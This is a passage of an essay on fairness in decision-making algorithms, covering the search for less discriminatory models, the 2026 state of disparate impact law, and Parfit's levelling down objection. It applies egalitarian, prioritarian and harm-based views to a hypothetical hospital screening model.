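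Companies might object that accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only for very accurate models. They measure utility as the true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times the false positive rate, where $\lambda$ is the weight on false positives. If group 1 has the larger share of qualified people, a model with equal selection rates can match the current model's utility whenever that utility is no higher than

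$$U^*=1-\min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1-b_2).$$

Here $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, $b_g$ is the share of its members who are qualified, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified in group 1 and 300 in group 2, and let $\lambda=1$. A perfect model selects 500 and 300. The way to equalise these numbers that loses the least utility is to select 200 unqualified people from group 2 as well. That is 200 of the 1,200 unqualified people overall, so the false positive rate becomes 17% and the utility 0.83. A lender whose model has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% has a utility of only 0.70, so it can't claim that equal selection rates must make its predictions worse. But the theorem's alternative relies on knowing who is really qualified, so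 although it refutes the claim of impossibility, it doesn't give the lender a model it could use.

Another objection is that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory algorithm is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. They also prove that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak excuse.

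A simple search can also narrow the gap. On the Adult income data, Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest on up to 100 random resamples of the training data and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate data. The gap on new cases shrank, on average, as they trained more versions, and utility didn't fall.

Their analysis deliberately takes the training data and what the model predicts as given. In the hospital's case, the main problem was the decision to predict costs. Someone who compared only models that predict costs might never have found the alternative that predicts illness.

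### Do the rules still stand?

The legal basis for both cases is weaker in late 2026 than when Meta settled. According to Next TV, the Justice Department said court oversight of Meta's ad system would last through June 2026. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta probably no longer has to meet the coverage targets or report to the reviewer.

Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department published a final rule on December 9, 2025, removing disparate impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal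 money, including most hospitals, and federal agencies, not private plaintiffs, enforce its disparate impact rules. The Department of Health and Human Services would probably enforce them against the hospital, but it is subject to the same order, so a federal complaint based only on disparate impact now has little chance.

Housing law has changed less. On January 14, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed rescinding its disparate impact regulations, which date from 2013 (Federal Register, 2026). The rescission was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) discussed it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. On September 17, the advocacy group NFHA (2026) described the administration as still moving to eliminate the disparate impact standard.

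Even a final rule wouldn't abolish disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains that the Supreme Court recognised them in a 2015 Texas housing case. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. But HUD's regulations also set out who has to prove what, and without them courts would have to decide who must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. State governments may also bring cases. On the day of NFHA's statement, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care.

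## Whether equality has value when nobody gains from it

A lender can close a gap in approval rates by turning away more people from the better-served group, and the new policy may legally count as a less discriminatory alternative even though nobody in the other group gains. Critics usually say that such changes do more harm than good. Some philosophers go further and say that the changes do no good at all. Whether these philosophers are right depends on why equality matters, if it does.

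### Telic and deontic egalitarians

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) separates two kinds of egalitarian. *Telic* egalitarians (from the Greek for "goal") believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians (from the Greek for "duty") don't think that an equal outcome is better, but aim for equality for some other moral reason, for example because people have a right to equal shares. They call inequality unjust, and on Parfit's account injustice always involves wrongdoing, so their objection is really to how the inequality came about.

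The two views differ on inequalities that are nobody's fault. A telic egalitarian can regret that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now, or that some people are born healthier than others, but a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in either case. Parfit also imagines people who are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unequally among them. Telic egalitarians have a reason to redistribute, but deontic egalitarians may not, depending on why they wanted equal shares. If they only wanted to avoid favouritism, they have nothing to correct, because nobody chose the unequal shares.

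A hospital's screening model can raise the same question. Suppose the model misses more cases in group B because the disease is harder to see on their scans, although the hospital took equal care over both groups. A telic egalitarian will still regret that B's patients fare worse, but a deontic egalitarian who is concerned only with favouritism will not. Both will object if the model misses more cases in B because the hospital never bothered to collect enough scans.

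Few telic egalitarians care only about equality. A pure egalitarian would have no reason to prefer a world where everyone thrives to one where everyone suffers equally. Most telic egalitarians also believe that it is better for people to be better off, a combination Parfit calls pluralist egalitarianism.

### The levelling down objection

Parfit's best-known objection applies to the telic view, even in its pluralist form:

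1. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that removes an inequality makes the outcome better in at least one respect.
2. Some changes remove an inequality by making the better-off worse off, without helping anybody.
3. Changes of that kind don't make the outcome better in any respect.
4. So inequality isn't bad in itself.

Parfit imagines a natural disaster that destroys everything the better-off have beyond what others have. He also imagines blinding everyone who can see, in a world where some people are already blind. On the telic view, each of these events would be good in one respect.

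The objector has to deny that the equality produced by blinding people has any value at all. Saying only that blinding them would be wrong isn't enough, because telic egalitarians agree. In the hospital case, the objector has to say that option P, which doubles the misses in group A and doesn't help group B, has nothing good about it.

The objection doesn't count against taking from some people to help others. Parfit imagines that, after a genetic change, all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons move one eye from each sighted baby to its twin. Parfit is inclined to think this policy justified. The policy would greatly benefit half of these children, whereas nobody gains from P.

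Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, rejects a possible egalitarian answer, that levelling down does help the people who have less because inequality is always bad *for* them. Before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it can't have been bad for people in Europe that people they had never heard of were better off in America. Inequality often causes envy or puts people in others' power, but on the telic view it is bad even without these effects.

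In both the 1995 lecture and the 2012 article, Parfit says the objection has great force but does not call it decisive. He writes in the article that it isn't absurd to claim that an outcome would be better in one way if everyone became equally badly off, though many people find this impossible to believe.

### Does the objection need a hidden premise?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin thinks people find the third premise obvious because they assume a more general principle, which he calls the Slogan. According to this principle, one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for somebody in some respect. If the Slogan is true, levelling down can't be an improvement of any kind, but Temkin argues that the Slogan is false.

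One counterexample comes from Parfit's own work on future generations. Suppose that a generation can either have children now and use up its natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it doesn't wait, the parents will be better off, but their children will have worse lives than the children they would have had later. Those later children would be different people, because they would come from different eggs and sperm. Not waiting is therefore worse for nobody, since the parents benefit, the children they have would otherwise never have existed, and the later children never exist to be harmed. Most people still think that not waiting is the worse policy.

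This refutes the Slogan as a claim about all outcomes, but a defender can limit the Slogan to outcomes that contain the same people. A critic of option P needs only this limited version, since the hospital's choice of model doesn't determine who exists.

Temkin's other counterexample avoids this limit. It compares two possible afterlives for the same people. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to how well they lived. In the second, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The Slogan implies that the second is not worse in any respect, but many people would say that it is worse with respect to justice.

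John Broome replies that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice and suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin answers that the saints may know nothing about the sinners, or may be glad for them, and doubts that the saints' lives would then go any worse. He also describes a version with no saints, in which mass murderers enjoy a reward that only a saint could deserve. If that is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the murderers. Broome thinks it isn't unjust, because desert only determines how people should fare compared with others. Temkin replies that it would then make no difference to justice whether decent people and thugs all had wonderful lives or all had wretched ones.

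Parfit thinks that comparing saints with sinners comes too close to the question in dispute, which is whether comparisons matter in themselves. He therefore leaves the saints out and asks whether it is bad that murderers go unpunished when punishing them would benefit nobody. People who believe in retribution say yes, so they must reject the Slogan. Parfit doesn't believe in retribution, but only because it seems to require an impossible kind of free will. If such freedom were possible, "it would help nobody" would not be a good enough reason to reject retribution. So even someone who thinks that nobody deserves to suffer has grounds to doubt the Slogan.

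Temkin also asks whether any theory of what is good for people would support the Slogan in the way that critics of equality need:

- If only pleasant experiences are good for people, the Slogan implies that justice and freedom matter only through the experiences they produce, which few people accept.
- If getting what one most deeply wants is good for people, then inequality is bad for everyone who deeply wants an equal society, so the Slogan can't show that it is harmless.
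- If some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, equality might be one of them.

These arguments are convincing against the Slogan, but the levelling down objection doesn't have to rely on it. In 2012 Parfit accepted that an outcome can be better even if it is better for no one, for example because someone keeps a promise. The objection assumes only that outcomes don't get better in any way when everyone suffers misfortunes that leave them equally badly off. This narrower claim is the third premise. Temkin would say that a critic who merely repeats it denies the value of equality without arguing against it.

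That is true, but telic egalitarians also rely on a judgement they can't prove. Temkin's is that undeserved inequality is unfair and that unfairness is bad. The dispute then depends on which judgement seems more secure when they conflict. Option P is a hard case for egalitarians because, to find something good in it, they have to believe that missing the disease in ten more patients contributes to fairness.

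### The pluralist reply

Most egalitarians answer that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Temkin believes that a world where everyone is blind is in one way better than a world where only some people are, but he would never blind anybody: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other values have terrible implications too if people pursue nothing else. Someone who cared only about justice would refuse to jail an innocent person for five minutes to save a million lives, yet people don't conclude from this that justice has no value.

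O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, calls the pluralist reply that other values can outweigh equality a knockdown response. O'Neill argues that if there were good independent reasons to think inequality bad in itself, the objection would give nobody a reason to change their mind, because this reply is always available. If the objection seems compelling, that only shows that those reasons were weak to begin with.

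Parfit answers that people should reject a theory that misidentifies which facts make outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. This seems right. A hospital director who turned down P but somewhat regretted losing the gain in equality would make the right decision, but might still have misunderstood what was wrong with the original model.

The reply also raises the question of how much weight equality should have. Parfit calls egalitarians *moderate* if they think an inequality never makes an outcome worse overall when it is worse for nobody, and *strong* if they think it sometimes does. Parfit shows that the moderate view is not trivial, because it doesn't imply that any benefit, however tiny, could outweigh any loss of equality. When inequality grows without hurting anyone, it grows because some people gain, so a large loss of equality always comes with large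 benefits. In other cases, a moderate can give equality a lot of weight.

The score $W$ from the discussion of the Pareto principle can make this precise. It adds up the welfare of two equal groups and subtracts $\lambda$ times the gap between them. Here are three outcomes that Parfit compares:

| Half the people | The other half | Score $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $200$ |
| 100 | 200 | $300-100\lambda$ |
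| 70 | 200 | $270-130\lambda$ |

A moderate prefers the second outcome to the first, which requires $\lambda$ to be below 1. The same person can consistently prefer the first outcome to the third if $\lambda$ is above $7/13$, or about 0.54, even though the better-off half would gain more than three times as much as the worse-off half would lose. Anyone with a weight between these two figures will sometimes give up a large total benefit for the sake of equality, but will never choose to level down, because their weight on the gap is below the threshold at which levelling down improves the score.

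### Priority instead of equality

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He begins his case for it with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a lot, and moving to the city would help the disabled child somewhat less. Nagel thinks that helping the disabled child is more urgent and calls this an egalitarian judgement. Parfit suspects that this judgement isn't about equality, because helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if that child had no healthy sibling.

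Parfit compares this with breathing at high altitude. Climbers find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, on the priority view, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because that person's own level is low, whether or not others have more.

The priority view can be written as

$$G=\sum_i f(u_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and $f$ rises with welfare, but less steeply at higher levels. Levelling down lowers $u_i$ for some people and raises it for nobody, so $G$ always falls. No part of the formula improves when a gap closes. Yet the view often favours equal shares, because moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises $G$ as long as the first person doesn't end up below where the second began.

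Prioritarianism can also explain some judgements that deontic egalitarianism can't. In Parfit's *Divided World*, neither half of humanity knows that the other exists. Either one half has a welfare level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone is at 140. Some people prefer the second state, although its average welfare is lower. Nobody has done anything wrong in the first, so deontic egalitarians have no complaint about it. A prioritarian can say that a gain of 40 for the worse-off half counts for more than a loss of 60 for the better-off half.

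Which state a prioritarian prefers depends on how steeply priority falls as people become better off. If $f$ is the logarithm, the unequal state ranks slightly higher, because $100\times200=20{,}000$ is more than $140\times140=19{,}600$. If $f(u)=-1/u$, which gives more priority to the worse off, the equal state ranks higher. The priority view doesn't determine which $f$ to use, and Parfit concedes that people have to rely on their judgement.

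In 2012 Parfit gave three reasons to take the view seriously as a rival to egalitarianism. It avoids the levelling down objection. It is simpler, since nobody has to decide how bad each pattern of inequality is. And the two views sometimes imply different actions, so people have to choose between them.

#### Two difficulties for the priority view

Temkin reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that prioritarians are closer to egalitarians than they think. Suppose that a hospital could give the same benefit to a well-off patient or to a badly off one. Prioritarians believe that the outcome is better if the badly off patient gets it. Since the benefit is equally large either way, something besides its size must make that outcome better. Prioritarians have therefore given up the idea that how good an outcome is depends only on how much people gain and lose.

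Temkin concludes that prioritarians shouldn't prefer their view to egalitarianism merely because it avoids the levelling down objection. This goes too far. Persson's argument shows that prioritarians can't rely on a strict version of the idea that only benefits to people matter, but they can still rely on the narrower claim that a change has nothing in its favour if it hurts some people and helps nobody.

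The other difficulty concerns risk. Parfit describes two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off (at 10) and the other very well off (at 80), but nobody knows which is which. Someone can raise either the badly off person to 20 or the well-off person to 91. Each stranger has an even chance of being either person, so the first option gives each an expected welfare of 50 and the second gives each 50.5. A prioritarian will probably choose the first, although the second is the better prospect for both. Parfit accepts this because the first option is certain to be better for the person who turns out to be badly off.

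The hospital faces a similar choice between R and S. S offers better odds to a sick patient who doesn't know their group, yet the priority view can rank R higher, as the sum of squares does. Prioritarians avoid levelling down, but they can't always appeal to what everyone would choose before knowing their own position.

### When inequality is bad because of what it does

O'Neill thinks the telic view makes equality "merely arithmetic" and doesn't explain why a difference between two numbers should matter so much. In O'Neill's *non-intrinsic egalitarianism*, inequality is bad because of the relations it creates. It stigmatises people with less, lets some people dominate others, damages self-respect, encourages servility and makes it harder for people to relate to each other as equals. These reasons overlap with those of the relational egalitarians. None of them applies in the Divided World,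 because its two halves have no relations at all, so O'Neill finds no egalitarian reason to prefer the equal state.

This gives O'Neill a different reply to the levelling down objection. An affluent society might be divided by class, with half the people at 100 and the other half at 150. If it became a classless society with everyone at 99, everyone would be worse off overall, but nobody would have to defer to anybody else. Someone might understandably see a real gain in this, even if they wouldn't choose it.

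O'Neill then removes the gains step by step. In the mildest version, levelling down makes everyone worse off overall but helps some people in some ways, for example by restoring their self-respect. In a harsher version, it helps nobody in any way, but O'Neill thinks that living as equals may have value beyond its benefits to particular people. In the harshest version, everyone falls to 75 and the two classes take turns oppressing each other, so welfare is equal but there is more domination than before. This is the only version in which O'Neill accepts that levelling down has nothing in its favour.

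O'Neill expects such cases to be rare, because in real societies a more equal distribution almost always weakens hierarchy. That may be true of income or land, but it is much less plausible for a hospital's error rates. Under option P, patients in group B get the same care as before. They gain no power or standing when the model starts to miss more disease in group A, and most of them will never hear of the change. If the hospital neglected group B when it built the model, it is still neglecting group B. P therefore comes close to O'Neill's harshest case, and an egalitarian who follows O'Neill can reject it without regret.

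Some levelling down even makes relations between groups worse. After federal courts ruled that Jackson, Mississippi, couldn't segregate its public facilities, the city closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed this, partly because the closure affected Black and white residents alike. By closing the pools, the city signalled to Black residents that it would rather have no pools than share them, but a gap metric for pool access would have recorded parity.

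### Parity as a duty

Supporters of parity in machine learning might avoid the objection by denying that they are telic egalitarians. Sune Holm, whose argument from equal chances is one of the main defences of equal error rates, reads parity criteria as a form of deontic egalitarianism. On this reading, a supporter can say that a hospital with unequal miss rates may be treating patients in group B unjustly without claiming that the outcome under P would be better in any way.

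This answers the objection as Parfit states it, because that version is about the value of outcomes. But O'Neill points out that critics can restate the objection as a claim about reasons for action. If the hospital has a duty to equalise its miss rates, it has a reason to adopt P, since P makes them equal. That conclusion seems as hard to believe as the claim that P makes the outcome better. O'Neill concludes that any view with a real duty to promote equality faces some form of the objection.

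Deontic egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by making the duty to reduce inequality conditional. Parfit suggests that they might see a reason to remove an inequality only when, and because, doing so benefits the people who are worse off. Or they might say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down to theirs. O'Neill regards such views as egalitarian only in a weakened sense.

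The conditional duty is much more sensible than the unconditional one, but the parity formulas don't require it. Matching rates satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds whether or not anyone in group B has gained. A hospital that accepted the conditional duty would have to look at what happened to each group, and it would give P no credit for closing the gap. So Holm's reading can protect people who defend parity, provided they accept that they don't owe anyone parity itself.

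On a deontic view, whether a gap is unjust depends on how it arose. A gap that comes from neglect is unjust, while a gap of the same size that comes from the biology of a disease may not be. Parity criteria don't distinguish between these cases, so a gap can give an investigator reason to look for an injustice but can't establish that there is one.

### Thomsen's harm-based account

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen drops parity altogether and holds that indirect discrimination is bad when, and because, it causes harm. A system discriminates indirectly when it doesn't use group membership but relies on features correlated with it, to the disadvantage of one group.

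Thomsen first uses the levelling-down objection against three kinds of parity. In each example, a hospital's system classifies tumours as malignant or benign. Untreated malignant tumours are dangerous, and the treatment has severe side effects.

- *Equal rates of positive answers.* Malignant tumours are more common in the majority, so the hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people.
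- *Equal accuracy.* The system is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% accurate for the minority, and nobody can improve the second figure. The hospital could equalise them only by making more mistakes about the majority.
- *Equal proportions of false positives among the errors.* Missed tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients, and the system makes fewer misses and more false alarms in the majority. The hospital could equalise the proportions by replacing some of the majority's false alarms with fatal misses.

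Thomsen sees no reason to make any of these changes and concludes that a lack of parity can't be what makes a system bad. This would only repeat Parfit's objection if it were meant as an argument against telic egalitarianism. But Thomsen adds that even committed egalitarians have little reason to defend parity, because they care about how well people's whole lives go, and error rates are a poor guide to that. Suppose that patients in group A are poorer than those in group B and die younger, although the hospital's model works better for group A. P then closes the gap in misses by hurting people who already have less, which increases the inequality between lives, so a telic egalitarian should oppose it.

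This is a serious problem for anyone who defends parity by appealing to the value of equality. Parity formulas are symmetrical, so they treat a disadvantaged group's loss the same as a privileged group's.

Thomsen then asks when a system harms the group it serves less accurately. If engineers could improve it for the minority without any loss to the majority, the avoidable errors are harms. If nobody could improve its accuracy for the minority, and no better way of diagnosing them exists, its lower accuracy doesn't harm them. By this standard, the problem with the hospital's original model is not the 10-point gap in itself but that R would serve group B better without making group A worse off.

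#### When someone has to lose

The harm-based account has more trouble when one group can gain only if the other loses. Thomsen's example is a university that admits the 100 applicants whom a model ranks highest. Retraining the model changes who gets in, but not how many miss out. If the amount of harm is also the same, the account seems unable to object even when most of the people who miss out are from a minority.

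Thomsen replies that the harm usually isn't the same. Members of disadvantaged groups often have fewer other opportunities, so a rejection hurts them more. Unequal treatment can also harm a whole group by spreading stereotypes, destroying trust and damaging self-respect. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses a good algorithm for majority patients and flips a coin for minority patients. Minority patients are harmed by the extra errors, and if they find out why, they will also feel humiliated, which is reasonable.

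This reply covers the cases most people worry about, but it doesn't cover every unfair system. Suppose an admissions model underrates applicants born in autumn. They are no more vulnerable than other applicants, would benefit just as much from a place, and never learn of the bias. The number of places is fixed, so the bias doesn't increase total harm, yet the rejected applicants seem to have a complaint. A deontic egalitarian can explain the complaint by pointing out that the university denied them equal consideration. Thomsen allows that things other than harm may make discrimination bad, and this example suggests that something does.

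The account can also favour levelling down in principle. Thomsen says that developers have a reason to promote equality as long as it prevents more harm, such as stigma, than the loss of accuracy causes. To justify P this way, the hospital would need evidence that its 10-point gap stigmatises patients in group B, that making the model worse for group A would end the stigma, and that this benefit outweighs ten more missed diagnoses for every 100 sick patients in A. It would also have to show that R couldn't end the stigma too. And if the hospital reaches parity by flipping a coin for some patients in group A, as equalized odds processing can require, it may humiliate them much as Thomsen's second hospital humiliates its minority patients.

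### Strict egalitarianism by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". Most of its measures define fairness as equal rates between groups, and many of its methods pursue equality while preserving as much overall accuracy as they can. Few researchers have argued that equality should come before everyone's welfare, but the field's methods give it that priority because researchers chose a mathematical definition of fairness that leaves welfare out.

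In Parfit's terms, a developer who requires exact parity and then maximises accuracy acts like a strong egalitarian, since no gain in accuracy can make up for a remaining gap. The charge fits such developers well, but it applies less well to developers who add only a small penalty for the gap, since they may be moderate egalitarians, and to auditors who use a gap only as a sign that something may be wrong.

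Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons against levelling down:

1. It harms the better-served group unnecessarily where a system's performance matters in its own right, as in medicine.
2. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity between groups and can add to stigma.
3. It doesn't achieve the substantive aims of equality law, which include improving the position of disadvantaged groups, and it wastes an opportunity to do so.
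4. It conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including the priority view, sufficientarianism and pluralist forms of egalitarianism.

The harm to patients is the strongest reason, because it holds whatever one thinks of equality. The argument about solidarity depends on how people react. Patients in group A might resent group B if they learned that the hospital had made their care worse for B's sake, but a shared burden can also bring people together. The appeal to theories of justice needs qualifying, because although pluralist egalitarians reject most levelling down overall, those who hold the telic view still see some value in it.

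Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider a case in which levelling down might be justified as a way to force social change. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to any couples while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. This didn't help same-sex couples directly, but it ended the county's part in unequal treatment and gave other couples a reason to want the dispute settled.

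This defence treats equality as a means, so it is compatible with Parfit's objections to the telic view. It also depends on conditions a hospital would find hard to meet. The county's refusal was public and temporary, the state could end the inequality by changing its rules, and couples could marry in a neighbouring county in the meantime. A hospital that adopted P would probably not announce that it had made its model worse, and patients with undiagnosed disease can't wait for better data on group B. Even if the pressure worked, the hospital could have paid for more scans without first harming anyone.

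The argument is stronger when the losses fall on the people who can fix the problem. A regulator could forbid a lender to use a profitable model until it works equally well for both groups, which would give the lender a reason to improve it. Some borrowers might be worse off in the meantime, so the regulator would still need to show that the improvement was likely and worth the delay.

### What each view must accept about P and S

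Telic egalitarians who take a gap in missed diagnoses to be a real inequality in people's lives must say that P is in one respect better than the original model and that S is in one respect worse, although S catches more disease in both groups. Moderates can add that P is worse overall and S better. With the score $W$, strong egalitarians prefer P to the original model if $\lambda$ is above 1. They reject S as well only if $\lambda$ is above 2, because S catches eight more patients and widens the gap by four points. Someone with a weight of 1.5 would level down but would also prefer S to the original model.

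Deontic egalitarians can say there is nothing good about P only if they give up the unconditional duty to equalise. They can object to S if the hospital chose it over R out of favouritism towards group A, and accept it if the hospital had a good reason, such as fewer total misses. The drawback is that the same figures can be just in one hospital and unjust in another, so an audit that records only error rates can't show whether they are just. Egalitarians who follow O'Neill have a similar problem, because they need to know whether the wider gap under S would lower group B's standing.

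Prioritarians, and those who judge systems only by harm, find it easiest to reject P. S is harder for them than it first appears. If the wider gap causes no further harm, they must say there is nothing to regret about it. They would have to say the same if the next version of the model lowered group A's misses from 4 to 0 and left group B's at 18, and about every later version that helped only patients in A. On the priority view, patients in B would never have grounds to complain merely that others were pulling ahead.

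Members of group B could still complain that the hospital had passed up chances to help them. They will often have grounds for this complaint, because engineers with the time and money to improve a model for group A could usually have spent some of it on group B. They lack those grounds only when nothing more can be done for B, and in that case stopping the improvements for A would not help anyone in B.
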